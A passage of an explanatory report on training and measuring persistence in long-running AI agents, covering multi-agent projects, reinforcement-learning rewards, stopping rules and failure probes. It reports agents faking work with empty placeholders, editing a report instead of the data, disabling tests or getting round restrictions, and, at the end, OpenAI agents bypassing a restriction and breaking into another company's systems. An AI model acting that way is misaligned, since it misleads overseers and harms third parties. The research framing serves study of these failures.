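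In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) reported a second run without Prove2Me or a researcher directing the work. One lead agent and 999 helpers completed the proof in 28.7 hours. They used Git to share proofs and an ordinary database to claim tasks, exchange notes and log finished work. The harness sent the lead 19 reminders of the time remaining, each encouraging it to keep going. The team used about a third as many output tokens as the first run, and its proof was one-seventh as long.

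This suggests that a stronger model can organise a large project with general-purpose tools. But people did part of the planning. They gave the agents the final theorem, 59 intermediate statements to prove, the necessary definitions and 47 results from the first run. The new run also had far more agents working in parallel, so the shorter time doesn't show how much the model or the harness improved.

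### The port of Bun

Sumner's project, in May 2026, also took 11 days but needed much closer supervision. Sumner used Claude to translate the 535,000 lines of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, who had access to an early version of Claude Fable 5.

Before the translation began, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust. Claude turned the discussion into a guide for the other agents, and a second file listed how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. After a trial on three files, Sumner started the agents on all 1,448. About two minutes later, they began to disrupt one another's work by running Git commands that set aside, restored or discarded uncommitted changes. Sumner banned these commands and divided the agents among four copies of the project.

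At the peak, about 64 agents worked at once. The first full translation produced about 16,000 compiler errors, which the harness saved to files and divided among the agents. Some agents put empty placeholders in place of functions that wouldn't compile. This removed the errors without completing the translation, so Sumner instructed the reviewers to reject such workarounds. For most of the 11 days, Sumner read the agents' output and had Claude change the loops when something went wrong.

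The main check was Bun's existing test suite, which could test the Rust version because it was written in a third language, TypeScript. Sumner merged the new version after confirming that every test had passed on all platforms and that the harness hadn't skipped any. By June, the Rust version was running inside Claude Code. Willison (2026) found independent evidence of this in the installed program, which contained the names of 563 Rust source files.

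The port still introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed. In one, an operation was placed inside a check that Rust removes from the released version of a program, so the code worked in development but failed for users. Bun's tests could catch only the faults they were written to detect, whereas Lean had to check every step of the Fermat proof.

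## How is persistence trained into a model?

A harness can send a model back to work, but it doesn't change the model's tendency to stop. Training can, by changing how likely the model is to produce the stop token in each situation. Developers often train the model first to imitate long rollouts by a stronger agent, then use reinforcement learning to reward its own successful attempts. Both methods can also make the model better at the work, so a higher score after training doesn't by itself show that the model has become more persistent.

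### Imitating long rollouts

In imitation, also called supervised fine-tuning, a developer records a capable agent at work and trains another model to predict what the agent wrote at each step. A record of a migration that took 100 passes contains 99 points where the agent called another tool and one where it ended its turn. The model learns both how often the agent stops, which is after 10% of passes in ten-pass records and 0.2% in 500-pass records, and what usually comes before a stop, such as a clean test run. Long records therefore give it practice at continuing from the middle of an unfinished job. However, *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (Dang, Just and Jia, 2026) reports signs that imitating too much of each record causes over-persistence.

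Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *KLong*, used imitation to train a model with 106 billion parameters to reproduce machine-learning research. Their main test was PaperBench, a benchmark that gives an agent a research paper and scores its code against a detailed list of requirements. A full attempt can take more than 12 hours, and the record doesn't fit in the model's context window. The researchers therefore cut each record into overlapping pieces and put the task and the agent's reading of the paper at the start of every piece. With invented pass numbers, the pieces might look like this:

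```
piece 1:   task and paper  +  passes 1-200
piece 2:   task and paper  +  passes 150-350
piece 3:   task and paper  +  passes 300-500
```

The model could then learn how to act at pass 450 without reading the previous 449. The records came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the researchers filtered them by quality and score.

After this training, the average run grew from 115 passes to 733 and from 1.5 hours to 8.9. The average score rose from 38.6 to 55.9 out of 100. We can't tell how much of that gain came from persistence, because the records also contained examples of a stronger model planning experiments and repairing code. Researchers could test this by making the earlier model keep working until it had also used about 733 passes. If its score barely changed, most of the gain would have come from better planning and coding.

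The harness also accounts for some of the persistence, because early in a run it blocks the tool that ends the task. If the earlier model worked under the same rule, the rule doesn't explain the increase, but KLong might still stop sooner in a harness without it.

*AREX-2* (Liu, 2026) describes a model trained on long records of an agent repeatedly improving its solutions to programming and machine-learning problems. The model's results kept improving as the number of permitted rounds grew, and it also did well on web research, a different kind of task. These results suggest that the model used the extra rounds productively, but they don't show when it would have stopped if it could choose.

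### What reinforcement learning strengthens

Imitation can teach a model only what its teacher did. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, and a common method compares several attempts at the same task. If attempt *i* receives the reward *r*ᵢ, its advantage is

*a*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes the choices in an attempt more probable if the attempt's advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Suppose the agent attempts the migration four times. One attempt finishes and earns a reward of 1, and the other three stop at file 30 and earn 0. The advantage is about +1.73 for the finished attempt and −0.58 for each of the others.

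If the successful agent broke a test at file 31, then found and repaired the fault, training reinforces the repair along with everything else in the attempt. That includes any pointless searches and any forbidden shortcut the grader missed.

*FC-SWE* (2026) describes a more direct way to train recovery. When a software repair fails its tests, the harness resets the attempt and starts another, giving the agent limited evidence about what went wrong. Each attempt has its own reward, so a successful second attempt gets full credit even though the first failed. The model can learn persistence, meaning the willingness to try again, as well as how to use evidence from the failure.

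### How a length penalty reverses the incentive

A penalty for each pass can make stopping early earn more reward than finishing, even when the agent is certain to succeed. Suppose the grader gives 0.01 for each converted file. The first 30 files take one pass each, but the other 70 are harder and take three. Stopping after file 30 uses 30 passes, and finishing uses 240.

| Charge per pass | Reward for stopping at file 30 | Reward for finishing |
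|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 0.002 | 0.30 − 0.06 = 0.24 | 1.00 − 0.48 = 0.52 |
| 0.004 | 0.30 − 0.12 = 0.18 | 1.00 − 0.96 = 0.04 |

Each remaining file adds 0.01 to the reward and takes three passes, so the agent does better to stop once the penalty exceeds about 0.0033 per pass. With a penalty of 0.004, training would teach the agent to convert the easy files and leave the hard ones, much as Greenblatt's agents did.

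Comparing attempts within a group can make even a tiny penalty matter. Suppose the reward is all-or-nothing and four attempts at a hard task all fail, after 10, 40, 70 and 200 passes. Without a penalty, all four rewards are 0 and the model learns nothing from them. With a penalty of 0.002 per pass, the advantages are about +0.97, +0.55, +0.14 and −1.66, so the attempt that gave up first scores best. A penalty one hundredth the size would give the same advantages, because they are divided by the group's standard deviation, which would shrink by the same factor. The model would then learn to give up quickly on tasks it can't yet do. Developers can avoid this by applying the penalty only to successful attempts, as some already do for models that write single answers.

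### Rare rewards

Without a length penalty, an all-or-nothing reward teaches the model something only when a group contains both successes and failures. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that a group of *n* attempts contains both is

1 − *p*ⁿ − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Persistence is harder to learn from longer tasks, because a group of attempts is less likely to contain both successes and failures. The migrating agent, with a 2% chance of stopping and a 1% chance of a ruinous error on each pass, finishes about 5% of the time. A group of eight attempts would contain both outcomes only 34% of the time, and a group of 32 would 81% of the time. If the migration were twice as long, the agent would finish about 0.24% of the time, and even a group of 32 would contain both outcomes only about 7% of the time.

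Pu, Li and colleagues used large groups to address this problem in *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026). Their method, CANOPY, trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday jobs in nine simulated applications. The agent writes code to operate the applications, and hidden tests check the result. In each of 90 training rounds, the agent attempted 90 tasks 32 times each, for a total of about 259,000 attempts.

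LOOP, a 2025 method for the same benchmark, left out the hardest tasks because they seemed to harm training. Pu and colleagues argue that the only problem with those tasks was that too few attempts succeeded. With groups of 32 attempts, the hardest tasks kept producing useful comparisons long after the model could reliably do the easy ones. Leaving them out lowered the final success rate by 6.0 percentage points. Using groups of eight lowered it by 16.4 points, but this also reduced the total number of attempts, so group size may not explain the whole drop. Each variant had only one training run.

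Some training programs average the learning signal within each attempt before averaging across attempts. A token in a 10,000-token attempt then counts a tenth as much as a token in a 1,000-token attempt, so each choice in a long recovery from an error gets a weaker learning signal. CANOPY gives every token that the model writes the same weight, and switching to averaging within each attempt first lowered the score by 5.4 points.

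CANOPY also has a small penalty for moving too far from the original model. Without this penalty, the model's choices became much less varied after about 70 rounds, and its progress stalled because it had stopped trying new approaches.

### More room to work, or a better model?

In the AppWorld experiment, Pu and colleagues tested the model with two budgets, both before and after training. The larger budget allowed twice as many passes and nearly twice as much text. This comparison partly separates the effect of training from the effect of a larger budget.

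| Model | Solved within 50 passes | Solved within 100 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.8% | 32.4% |
| After training | 79.5% | 83.2% |

Increasing the budget raised the untrained model's score by 9.6 points, while training raised it by 56.7 points with no increase in budget. Running out of budget was therefore a fairly small part of the untrained model's problem. But these figures alone don't show how much of the gain from training came from persistence and how much from skill, because an agent may end its turn well before reaching its limit.

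Results from repeated attempts also suggest, but do not prove, that training increased the model's skill. With the larger budget and four attempts at each task, the untrained model solved 58.9% of the tasks at least once. The trained model solved 86.9% in the single run submitted to the benchmark's leaderboard. If the untrained model had all the necessary skill and only stopped at random, the extra attempts should have closed more of this gap. However, a model that had the skill but gave up at the same difficult step every time would still fail all four attempts.

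The method also raised a smaller model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a software repair benchmark, from 31.3% to 47.9%. A larger budget added another 2.3 points. In that experiment, an attempt received a reward of −0.2 if it produced no usable repair and 0 if it produced a wrong one. This discourages an agent from quitting without a repair, but it would presumably also penalise an honest report that the task was impossible. A developer who wants agents to stop safely would have to reward such reports separately.

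### Which actions earned the reward?

After a successful run of several hundred actions, the final reward doesn't show which actions helped. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. It gets harder as tasks get longer, even if each decision stays equally easy.

*On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, ICML 2026) tested the effect of task length by varying only the number of actions needed to finish, while keeping the rules and the kind of reasoning the same. Increasing the length alone made training severely unstable. It was hard for the model to produce successful sequences of actions to learn from, and hard for the training method to identify which actions had caused success or failure.

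Kim and colleagues then shortened the tasks by letting the agent bundle several steps into one action and by dividing the overall goal into subgoals. Both changes made training more stable and improved performance on Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation. In the migration, a tool that converts ten files at once would reduce 100 passes to ten. With a 2% chance of stopping on each pass, the agent's chance of avoiding an early stop would rise from 13% to 82%, even though it would be no more inclined to persist. Better results on long tasks after this kind of change may therefore just mean that the agent had fewer opportunities to stop.

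Agents trained on the shorter tasks could often do longer ones too, which is some evidence against the idea that training on short tasks makes agents stop early. But this may not carry over to other kinds of task, because an agent can see how much of a Sudoku grid is left to fill, but may have nothing to remind it of 70 unconverted files in other folders.

*State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) had a less encouraging result with a very small model. After imitation training on four-step tasks, the model completed all the four-step test tasks, but only 25% of those with eight steps and none with 16. When the researchers gave it correct histories and asked for the next action, it chose correctly 69% of the time on eight-step tasks and 50% on 16-step tasks. A more persistent model with the same accuracy would still have failed most of the longer tasks, so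 the main problem was lack of skill. The longer tasks also contained more to keep track of, which may be why practice on short ones carried over so poorly.

A developer can instead lengthen the tasks gradually. Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) join simple problems into chains in which later problems depend on earlier answers. They lengthen the chains during training and reward the model only for the outcome. If the model gets each step right 80% of the time, it will complete a two-step chain 64% of the time but a ten-step chain only 11% of the time, so short chains give it many more successes to learn from at first. Once its accuracy reaches 95% per step, it will complete 60% of the ten-step chains and can start learning from those.

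KLong's reinforcement learning applies the same idea to time. After the imitation stage had raised the score to 55.9, Liu and colleagues trained the model with a limit of two hours per attempt, then four, then six, and the score rose to 57.3, then 58.7, then 62.6. The number of passes again rose along with the score. The gains over the imitation stage were smaller on tasks the model had not trained for, and could be due to chance. It solved 314 of 500 problems on SWE-bench Verified, up from 304, and 8 of 48 on a difficult version of Terminal-Bench, up from 7.

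### Partial credit

KLong's reward depends on how many of the paper's requirements the code meets. This partial credit lets training compare attempts even when none is complete. In the migration, an attempt that converts 60 files would score 0.6 and one that stops at 30 would score 0.3, so the model could learn to continue long before it first completed the task.

The disadvantage of partial credit is that the hundredth file adds no more reward than the first, whereas an all-or-nothing reward gives nothing to an agent that stops at file 99. Partial credit can also encourage a quick design that passes several tests but can never pass the rest. When Pu and colleagues replaced their all-or-nothing reward with the share of tests passed, the success rate fell by 1.8 points. The difference is small and comes from single training runs, but it suggests that partial credit is unnecessary when a large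 group of attempts usually contains some successes. Partial credit is probably more useful on tasks like those in PaperBench, where even strong models rarely meet every requirement.

Other methods try to give more precise credit for individual actions. *FC-SWE* describes one called GiGPO, which adds comparisons between steps taken from the same state. If several attempts reach the same failing test, for example, training can compare what each agent did next.

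*Agentic ESOpt* (2026) makes a small change throughout the model's parameters, runs complete tasks with the changed model and uses the results to adjust the original, without assigning credit to individual actions. On Sudoku, a model trained with a standard method based on group comparisons gradually added unnecessary moves, while one trained with this method stayed close to the shortest solution. One likely reason is that the standard method also reinforced the wasted moves in successful attempts, although the researchers caution that their measurements don't fully establish the cause. If this explanation is right, ordinary reinforcement learning can produce some over-persistence even when the reward doesn't favour long runs.

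### Expensive rollouts

Long attempts are slow and costly, and training needs many of them. A single attempt at a web research task can require hundreds of searches. In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues replaced the live web with a local collection of pages. This cut the cost of searching from $4,548 to $17.52 and each attempt's wait for results from 186 seconds to 0.8. Agents trained this way did at least as well on the live web as agents trained on it. Storing pages in advance speeds up searches, but it can't shorten an experiment that takes six hours to run.

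KLong's time limits caused a different delay. Most attempts reached the limit at about the same time, so the grading model had many to grade at once while the computers running the agents sat idle. The researchers used the idle computers to begin attempts for the next round, and carried over any unfinished ones.

Training on a moderate budget and allowing more work later can save compute. Pu and colleagues trained a model with 50 passes and tested it with 100. On a harder set of AppWorld tasks that included unfamiliar applications, the larger budget raised the trained model's success rate from 54.6% to 66.1%. What the model had learned remained useful in attempts at least up to twice as long as those in training.

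### Training across a full context window

A longer context window doesn't remove the need to train on long tasks. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on such tasks, distinguishes between the number of steps a task needs, the amount of text a model can read at once, and whether a system keeps information between sessions. A model could read an entire project and still stop after 30 files, or keep working but lose its place whenever the harness cleared its context.

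*Coding Agent Memory Post-Training II* (2026) describes training environments designed to clear the context. As the conversation approaches its limit, the model has to write a short continuation file on the state of the task. The harness checks that the file is valid, clears the conversation but keeps the files in the agent's workspace, and gives the model only the continuation file's location. To carry on, the model has to open the file and use what it wrote. The environments cover long tasks, such as office work and website development, in which later steps depend on information from earlier ones.

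When an agent's context is cleared during a run, the reward for the outcome also has to apply to what the agent did before that point. Suppose the agent writes a continuation file at pass 200 that omits the 70 remaining files, then reads it after the context is cleared and ends its turn at pass 250. If training judged only what happened after the clearing, it would discourage the stop but would not teach the model to write better notes. It might also teach the model to disregard accurate notes that say the work is finished. *FC-SWE* describes a method called CompactionRL that estimates advantages across the points where context is compacted, so that a result after compaction can also affect what the model learns to do before it.

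### Sequences of tasks without resets

Most training gives the agent a fresh workspace and an empty history for each task, but an always-on agent carries its files, notes and mistakes from one task to the next. To study this difference, Romain Froger and colleagues turned two existing benchmarks, GAIA2 and SWE-Bench Pro, into sequences of tasks. They found that agents became less reliable as material from earlier tasks accumulated (*No Reset*, reported in Voss, 2026, *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform*).

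Froger and colleagues then trained agents on whole sequences so they could learn how an action in one task affects later ones. In the migration, an agent that leaves the project in a broken state might still get full credit for that task if the grader misses the fault. In a sequence, the next task would be harder and the agent would get less credit. According to Voss, this training improved reliability and also helped on kinds of task the agents had not trained on, but Voss gives no figures, so it is hard to judge how much the method helps. "Persistent" here refers mainly to what an agent carries forward, so an agent could handle its old files well and still give up easily on each new task.

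Keeping the old state isn't always an advantage. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long data-analysis sessions, reset the environment once partway through some of them. The reset helped agents that had been doing badly and hurt agents that had been doing well. The agents also took about four fewer steps per request late in a session than early on. This may be partly because they could reuse earlier work, but the researchers suggest that they also explored and checked less. Training on sequences could address that decline, provided later tasks expose the errors an agent failed to check for.

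*CRONOS (2026)* tested robot-control models on four tasks in a row. OpenVLA, one of these models, succeeded on the second task 26% of the time after ordinary training, with a reset for each short episode, and 40% of the time after training with longer stretches between resets. The two versions were about equally good at the first task, so the improvement came mainly from handling the situation that the first task had left behind. A robot arm's problems differ from those of a coding agent, but the design separates skill at a single task from the ability to keep going through several.

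### What the laboratories have disclosed

Anthropic and OpenAI have said they train models for long runs. Anthropic trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to pace its work according to the space left in its context window. OpenAI announced in November 2025 that it had trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to work across several context windows, using compaction to move from one to the next.

Neither account includes the reward formula, the lengths of the training tasks or a comparison with an otherwise identical model. Outsiders therefore can't tell from these accounts whether either company penalizes its agents for length, or how much of the improvement comes from persistence. OpenAI's experimental "Persistent mode" for Codex doesn't resolve this, because a harness could implement the mode using a model that had no special training.

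## When should an agent give up?

An agent should continue while the expected gain from more work outweighs the resources it would use and the damage it might do. Effort already spent shouldn't affect the decision, because stopping won't recover it. The gain is hard to estimate, since an agent that keeps failing may be close to success or may be attempting something impossible.

### A stopping rule

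Suppose that a task has a 20% chance of being impossible. If it is possible, each hour of work has a 20% chance of finishing it, however many hours have already failed. Bayes' rule gives the chance that the task is impossible after *n* failed hours:

P(impossible) = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8ⁿ).

After ten failed hours, the probability that the task is impossible is about 70%. If the task is possible, the next hour has a 20% chance of success, so the overall chance that the next hour succeeds is 30% × 20%, or about 6%.

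| Failed hours | Chance that the task is impossible | Chance that the next hour succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 16% |
| 1 | 24% | 15% |
| 5 | 43% | 11% |
| 10 | 70% | 6% |
| 15 | 88% | 2% |
| 20 | 96% | 1% |

If finishing the task is worth $500 and an hour of work costs $20, another hour is worthwhile as long as its chance of success is above 4%. The agent should therefore give up after 13 failed hours. If each hour also carries a 1% chance of causing $2,000 in damage, the expected cost of an hour rises to $40 and the threshold to 8%, so the agent should give up after nine failed hours.

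Looking only one hour ahead works in this example because the chance of success falls with every failure. It can go wrong when the agent could spend an hour learning something that would help it decide what to do next. Suppose that after ten failed hours, the agent could run a one-hour test that can't finish the task but will show for certain whether it is possible. The test loses $20 if the agent considers only that hour. But the task has a 30% chance of being possible, and if it is, finishing it would take five more hours on average and yield a net gain of $400. The test is therefore worth about $100 after its own cost, while continuing without it is worth only about $17.

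*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) turns this into a rule for an agent that can hand a problem to someone else. At each step, the agent compares the expected loss from asking for help with the loss from taking one more step plus the expected loss from acting as well as possible afterwards. New evidence leaves the agent's confidence unchanged on average, but it is still valuable because it may change the decision. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026) similarly compares the payoff from stopping now with the best payoff available at any later point.

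### Agents that recognise an obstacle and carry on

Failing for an hour is weak evidence that a task is impossible, but an agent often sees stronger evidence, such as an error showing that it doesn't have permission to edit a file. *Knowing When to Stop: The Evidence-Action Gap in Coding Agents* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do after seeing such evidence. The researchers took 102 solvable software repair tasks and added faults, some of which could be removed only with outside help. For each run, a program identified the step at which the agent had seen enough to know that it needed help.

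Across eight models, the agents reached this point in nearly every run, after 7.5 steps on average. They then made about 39 more tool calls, and 34% of the runs used all 80 permitted steps. The agents could have stopped honestly by submitting their work and marking it as unverified. In about 4% of runs, they made an unsafe request, such as trying to get around a restriction or disabling a test. All the detected unsafe requests came after the evidence was sufficient.

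The researchers then added a tool for handing the problem to a person, with instructions on when to use it. The share of runs that used up their steps fell from 34% to 6.7%, and the share with unsafe requests after the evidence was sufficient fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. The tool also made some agents give up too soon. In ten runs, an agent asked for help and submitted no repair, although the fault would have cleared after two failed calls. In 36% of their requests for help, agents didn't fully explain what they had already done or checked, so the person taking over might have to repeat work.

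An agent might carry on because it misjudges the evidence, or because it judges the evidence correctly but doesn't act on it. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, distinguished between these explanations by giving agents a search tool that sometimes returned irrelevant text. When it did, the agents called the results useless 97–100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents later answered at most 7% of the questions on their own. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and answered only one unprompted. When the researchers forced it to answer, it got 114 right.

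Telling agents about their budget didn't solve the problem. Three smaller models mostly waited until their last permitted action to answer, and when the researchers doubled the budget from eight actions to 16, the models waited twice as long and did no better. A rule in the harness did work. Once an agent had judged five results in a row useless, the harness allowed it only to answer. With this rule, Haiku's average success rate across working and failing tools rose from 50% to 60%. Five was a sensible number for short factual questions, but a research project might need many more failures before it made sense to leave a source.

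*Knowing When to Quit* (Guan, Zeng et al., 2026) found that models kept reasoning about arithmetic puzzles that were beyond their ability, even when instructions encouraged them to admit that they didn't know. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 models on pairs of similar tasks, one to carry out and one to decline. The best model handled both correctly in 59.5% of pairs. Of the tasks that called for action, 36% were completed by every model, but only 9% of the tasks that should have been declined were correctly declined by every model.

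### When more work breaks a finished solution

An agent can also persist too long after it has succeeded. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists continuing past completion separately from repeating the same steps without reason. Continuing past completion wastes money, as looping on an unsolved problem does, but it can also destroy a correct result.

Dang and colleagues studied how imitation training affects this. In October 2026, they reported training copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the same 59,407 rollouts by a stronger model, varying only how much of each rollout the copy learned from. They tested each copy on Terminal-Bench, with eight attempts at every task. The lengths in the table are tokens of training text, so "4K" means the copy trained on only the first 4,096 tokens of a rollout. These lengths don't limit how long the trained agent can run.

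| Tokens kept from each rollout | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 78 | 24 | 10 hours |
| 8K | 97 | 25 | 22 hours |
| 12K | 111 | 29 | 35 hours |
| 16K | 110 | 26 | 51 hours |

Dang and colleagues conclude that the 4K model persisted too little, the 12K model about the right amount and the 16K model too much. The 4K model had seen few examples of an agent recovering from a mistake. On a task to collect data from a website, it never recovered after seeing the fault. In some attempts, it dismissed the fault as acceptable or edited the final report instead of the corrupted data.

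Going from 12K to 16K barely changed the total, but 11 tasks improved and 13 got worse. The gains were mostly on tasks that required a long recovery. One such task was to update the build of an old Fortran program, which has to fail before the agent can repair it. The 12K model succeeded in three of eight attempts and the 16K model in seven. The 16K model also solved a maze that none of the others had. The largest loss was on a Git task, where successes fell from seven to three.

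Extra work can do damage. In several failed attempts at the website task, the 16K model wrote a working program, then tried to fix a small formatting problem. It either kept making corrections or introduced an error that broke the program. A harness could limit this damage by returning to the last version that passed its tests. In a task using the text editor Vim, the 8K model succeeded five times and averaged 13 passes per attempt, while the 16K model succeeded three times and averaged 23.

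The evidence that 16K is too much is weaker than the evidence that 4K is too little. The 12K model did worse than the 16K model on both the website task (three successes against five) and the Vim task (one against three). The website runs were about as short at 12K as at 8K, yet successes fell from eight to three, so something other than over-persistence must have contributed. Successful runs got longer on average between 12K and 16K, from 10.8 passes to 12.7, but this may partly be because the 16K model solved more of the tasks that need long runs. There were only eight attempts per task, so the researchers treat a difference of one or two successes as noise.

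The best length also depends on the training method. Training a model first on 8K tokens and then on longer rollouts of up to 16K raised the number of successful attempts from 110 to 123. Selecting the later parts that were already most predictable to the model raised it to 126. This model had more rounds of training on the longer rollouts, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that long examples aren't harmful in themselves.

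### Asking a model whether it will fail

To apply the stopping rule, an agent must estimate its chances of success. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could do this in *BAGEN*. They recorded runs by five models on box-pushing puzzles, search questions, software repairs and the management of a simulated warehouse, then replayed each run and asked the same model after every turn how much more of its budget it would need. The model could give a range or say that it could not succeed within the budget, which was only 2,500 tokens on the puzzles.

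The models were too optimistic. In all 20 combinations of model and task type, they underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. In runs that eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and that rate fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run. Models that were worse at a task tended to be more optimistic about it. This bias may not hold for every kind of forecast, since the agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem predicted weeks for work that took hours.

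Lin and colleagues then calculated that stopping each run the first time the model output "impossible" would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Stopping a run that would have succeeded is called a false abort, and the opposite error, continuing a run that is going to fail, is called a false continue.

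| Model | Tokens saved on failed runs | Failed runs never stopped | Rate of false aborts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 64% | 91 of 215 | 6.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 82 of 183 | 3.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 98 of 221 | 2.8% |
| Qwen3 235B | 39% | 166 of 306 | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28% | 107 of 169 | 2.2% |

The false-abort rate is per prediction, not per run. A model makes many predictions during a run, and a single "impossible" ends it, so even a low rate can stop a noticeable number of runs that would have succeeded.

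About 97% of the false aborts came from the warehouse, where the researchers set targets and budgets so that half of the cases were unreachable. There were no false aborts on software repairs, and the savings there ranged from 7% to 51%. These results are encouraging for coding agents, although they come from just 64 runs per model.

Whether early stopping is worthwhile depends on what else the money could buy. Suppose that 100 runs cost the same amount each and 60 succeed. Early stopping saves half of the tokens on the 40 failures, which frees enough money for 20 more runs, but it also loses three successes. If plenty of similar tasks are waiting, the 20 extra runs should produce about 12 successes, for a net gain of about nine. If there are no other tasks and each success is worth ten times the cost of a run, the developer saves the cost of 20 runs but loses successes worth the cost of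 30.

Some of the models' difficulty may lie in how they express a forecast. Lin and colleagues trained a small model on puzzle runs labelled with the correct answer, and its accuracy at predicting success or failure rose from 25.5% to about 90%. Half of the test cases were impossible, so a model that always gave the same valid answer would have scored 50%. The original model was therefore probably struggling with the answer format too. Predicting the resources a run still needed was harder. Even after further training, the model's predicted range contained the true figure only 47% of the time.

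### Detecting failure inside the model

A model's internal activity can contain signs of failure before its behaviour does. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) looked for these signs with linear probes, which are simple statistical models that calculate a score from the numbers inside a language model at a given point. Ruan and colleagues trained the probes on completed runs to predict whether a run would fail. They used three small language models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, on a text-based crafting game and a simulated online shop.

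For one model playing the crafting game, the probe's score after the first round was higher for a failed run than for a successful one 86% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. A method that used only visible signs, such as error messages and output length, was barely better than guessing at that stage.

The researchers placed a check after each of the first six rounds. If the probe's score was above a threshold, the harness would end the run:

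```
after each of the first six rounds:
    score = probe(model's internal activity)
    if score > threshold for this round:
        stop the run
```

A successful run has to pass all six checks, so false aborts can add up. If two checks each pass 98% of successful runs, together they pass 98% when they reject the same runs, but only 96% when they reject different ones. Ruan and colleagues therefore chose all six thresholds together, to save as many tokens as possible while keeping a set share of the successful runs.

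| Task and model | Tokens saved when keeping 90% of successes | Tokens saved when keeping 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Crafting, Qwen-2.5-7B | 60.2% | 45.0% |
| Crafting, Qwen3-1.7B | 47.3% | 26.8% |
| Crafting, Llama-3.2-3B | 34.7% | 17.2% |
| Shop, Qwen3-1.7B | 54.9% | 41.5% |
| Shop, Qwen-2.5-7B | 35.9% | 20.6% |
| Shop, Llama-3.2-3B | 24.7% | 13.6% |

These percentages are shares of all tokens, whereas *BAGEN* reports savings on failed runs only. The losses are also on a different scale because they are shares of successful runs. Keeping 90% of successes would lower a 40% success rate to 36%.

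With the 95% target, stopping based on visible behaviour alone saved 9.9% of the tokens for Qwen3-1.7B in the shop, compared with about 42% for the probe. But a probe has to read the model's internal activity, which companies selling access to closed models don't normally provide. Ruan and colleagues measured only tokens, so the savings in time and money are unknown.

A developer who wants a guarantee needs a separate set of successful runs to test the checks on. Suppose the checks should keep at least a share *ρ* of successes, and the developer wants 95% confidence in this. Even if the checks stop none of the test runs, the number of successful runs needed is at least

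*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(*ρ*).

A 95% target requires 59 successes, and a 99% target requires 299. If an agent succeeds in only 5% of runs, as the migrating agent did when it had small chances of stopping and of making an error, collecting 299 successes would take about 6,000 runs. The guarantee also applies only to tasks like those in the test, so it is hardest to get for long, unusual projects, where a wasted run uses the most resources.

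An early mistake may doom a run even when the task is possible. If a fresh attempt would avoid the mistake, the harness should restart the agent, perhaps with a note about what went wrong. Ruan and colleagues didn't test whether spending the saved tokens on new attempts would solve more tasks.

### Uncheckable success and costs to other people

These studies all use tasks where researchers can tell whether an agent has succeeded. The invented example also assumes this, since the agent learns at the end of each hour whether it has finished. But someone who asks an agent to explain a fall in sales, or to find a promising research direction, may not know for months whether the answer is any good. The agent then has no clear failures to count, and there are no reliable outcomes for training a probe. The agent could stop when further work no longer changes its answer, but it would also stop if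 it had settled on a wrong explanation. Its own assessment is unreliable too, since Anthropic found that agents tend to praise their own mediocre work.

Most of the studies also count only the operator's costs, such as tokens and tool calls. But an agent may overload a web service that other people pay for, or destroy their data by changing a shared system. In the first example, an agent that ignored the expected $20 of damage per hour would work for 13 hours instead of nine, and every extra hour would look worthwhile to its operator. When agents ask for help, people also have to spend time reading their reports and removing the obstacles. Chen, Zhao and colleagues counted the agents' tool calls but not this time, so the best rate of handovers is probably lower than their results alone suggest.

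Optimism makes this worse, because an agent that overestimates its chance of success will also accept too much risk to achieve it. Some tasks in ExploitGym, a security benchmark on which OpenAI ran its agents, are impossible, so no success could offset the damage an agent does while attempting them. An agent should obey a ban however large the expected gain. The stopping rule can help it choose among permitted actions, and when none of them is worth taking, it should stop and report why. Developers can reward that choice in training.

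## What went wrong when OpenAI ran highly persistent models?

In 2026, OpenAI reported two episodes in which agents met an obstacle and bypassed restrictions instead of stopping to report it. In one, a model spent an hour getting around a restriction to publish a result. In the other, hundreds of agents broke into another company's systems during a security test. OpenAI had built the models in both episodes for long or persistent work. But the agents in the security test also faced impossible tasks, had learned to cheat during training and influenced one another, so persistence may explain only part of what they did.

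### An hour spent getting round a restriction

OpenAI's post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes a general-purpose model the company designed to work on its own for very long periods. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known conjecture in geometry. The company allowed limited, monitored use of the model internally and soon saw behaviour that its evaluations had missed.

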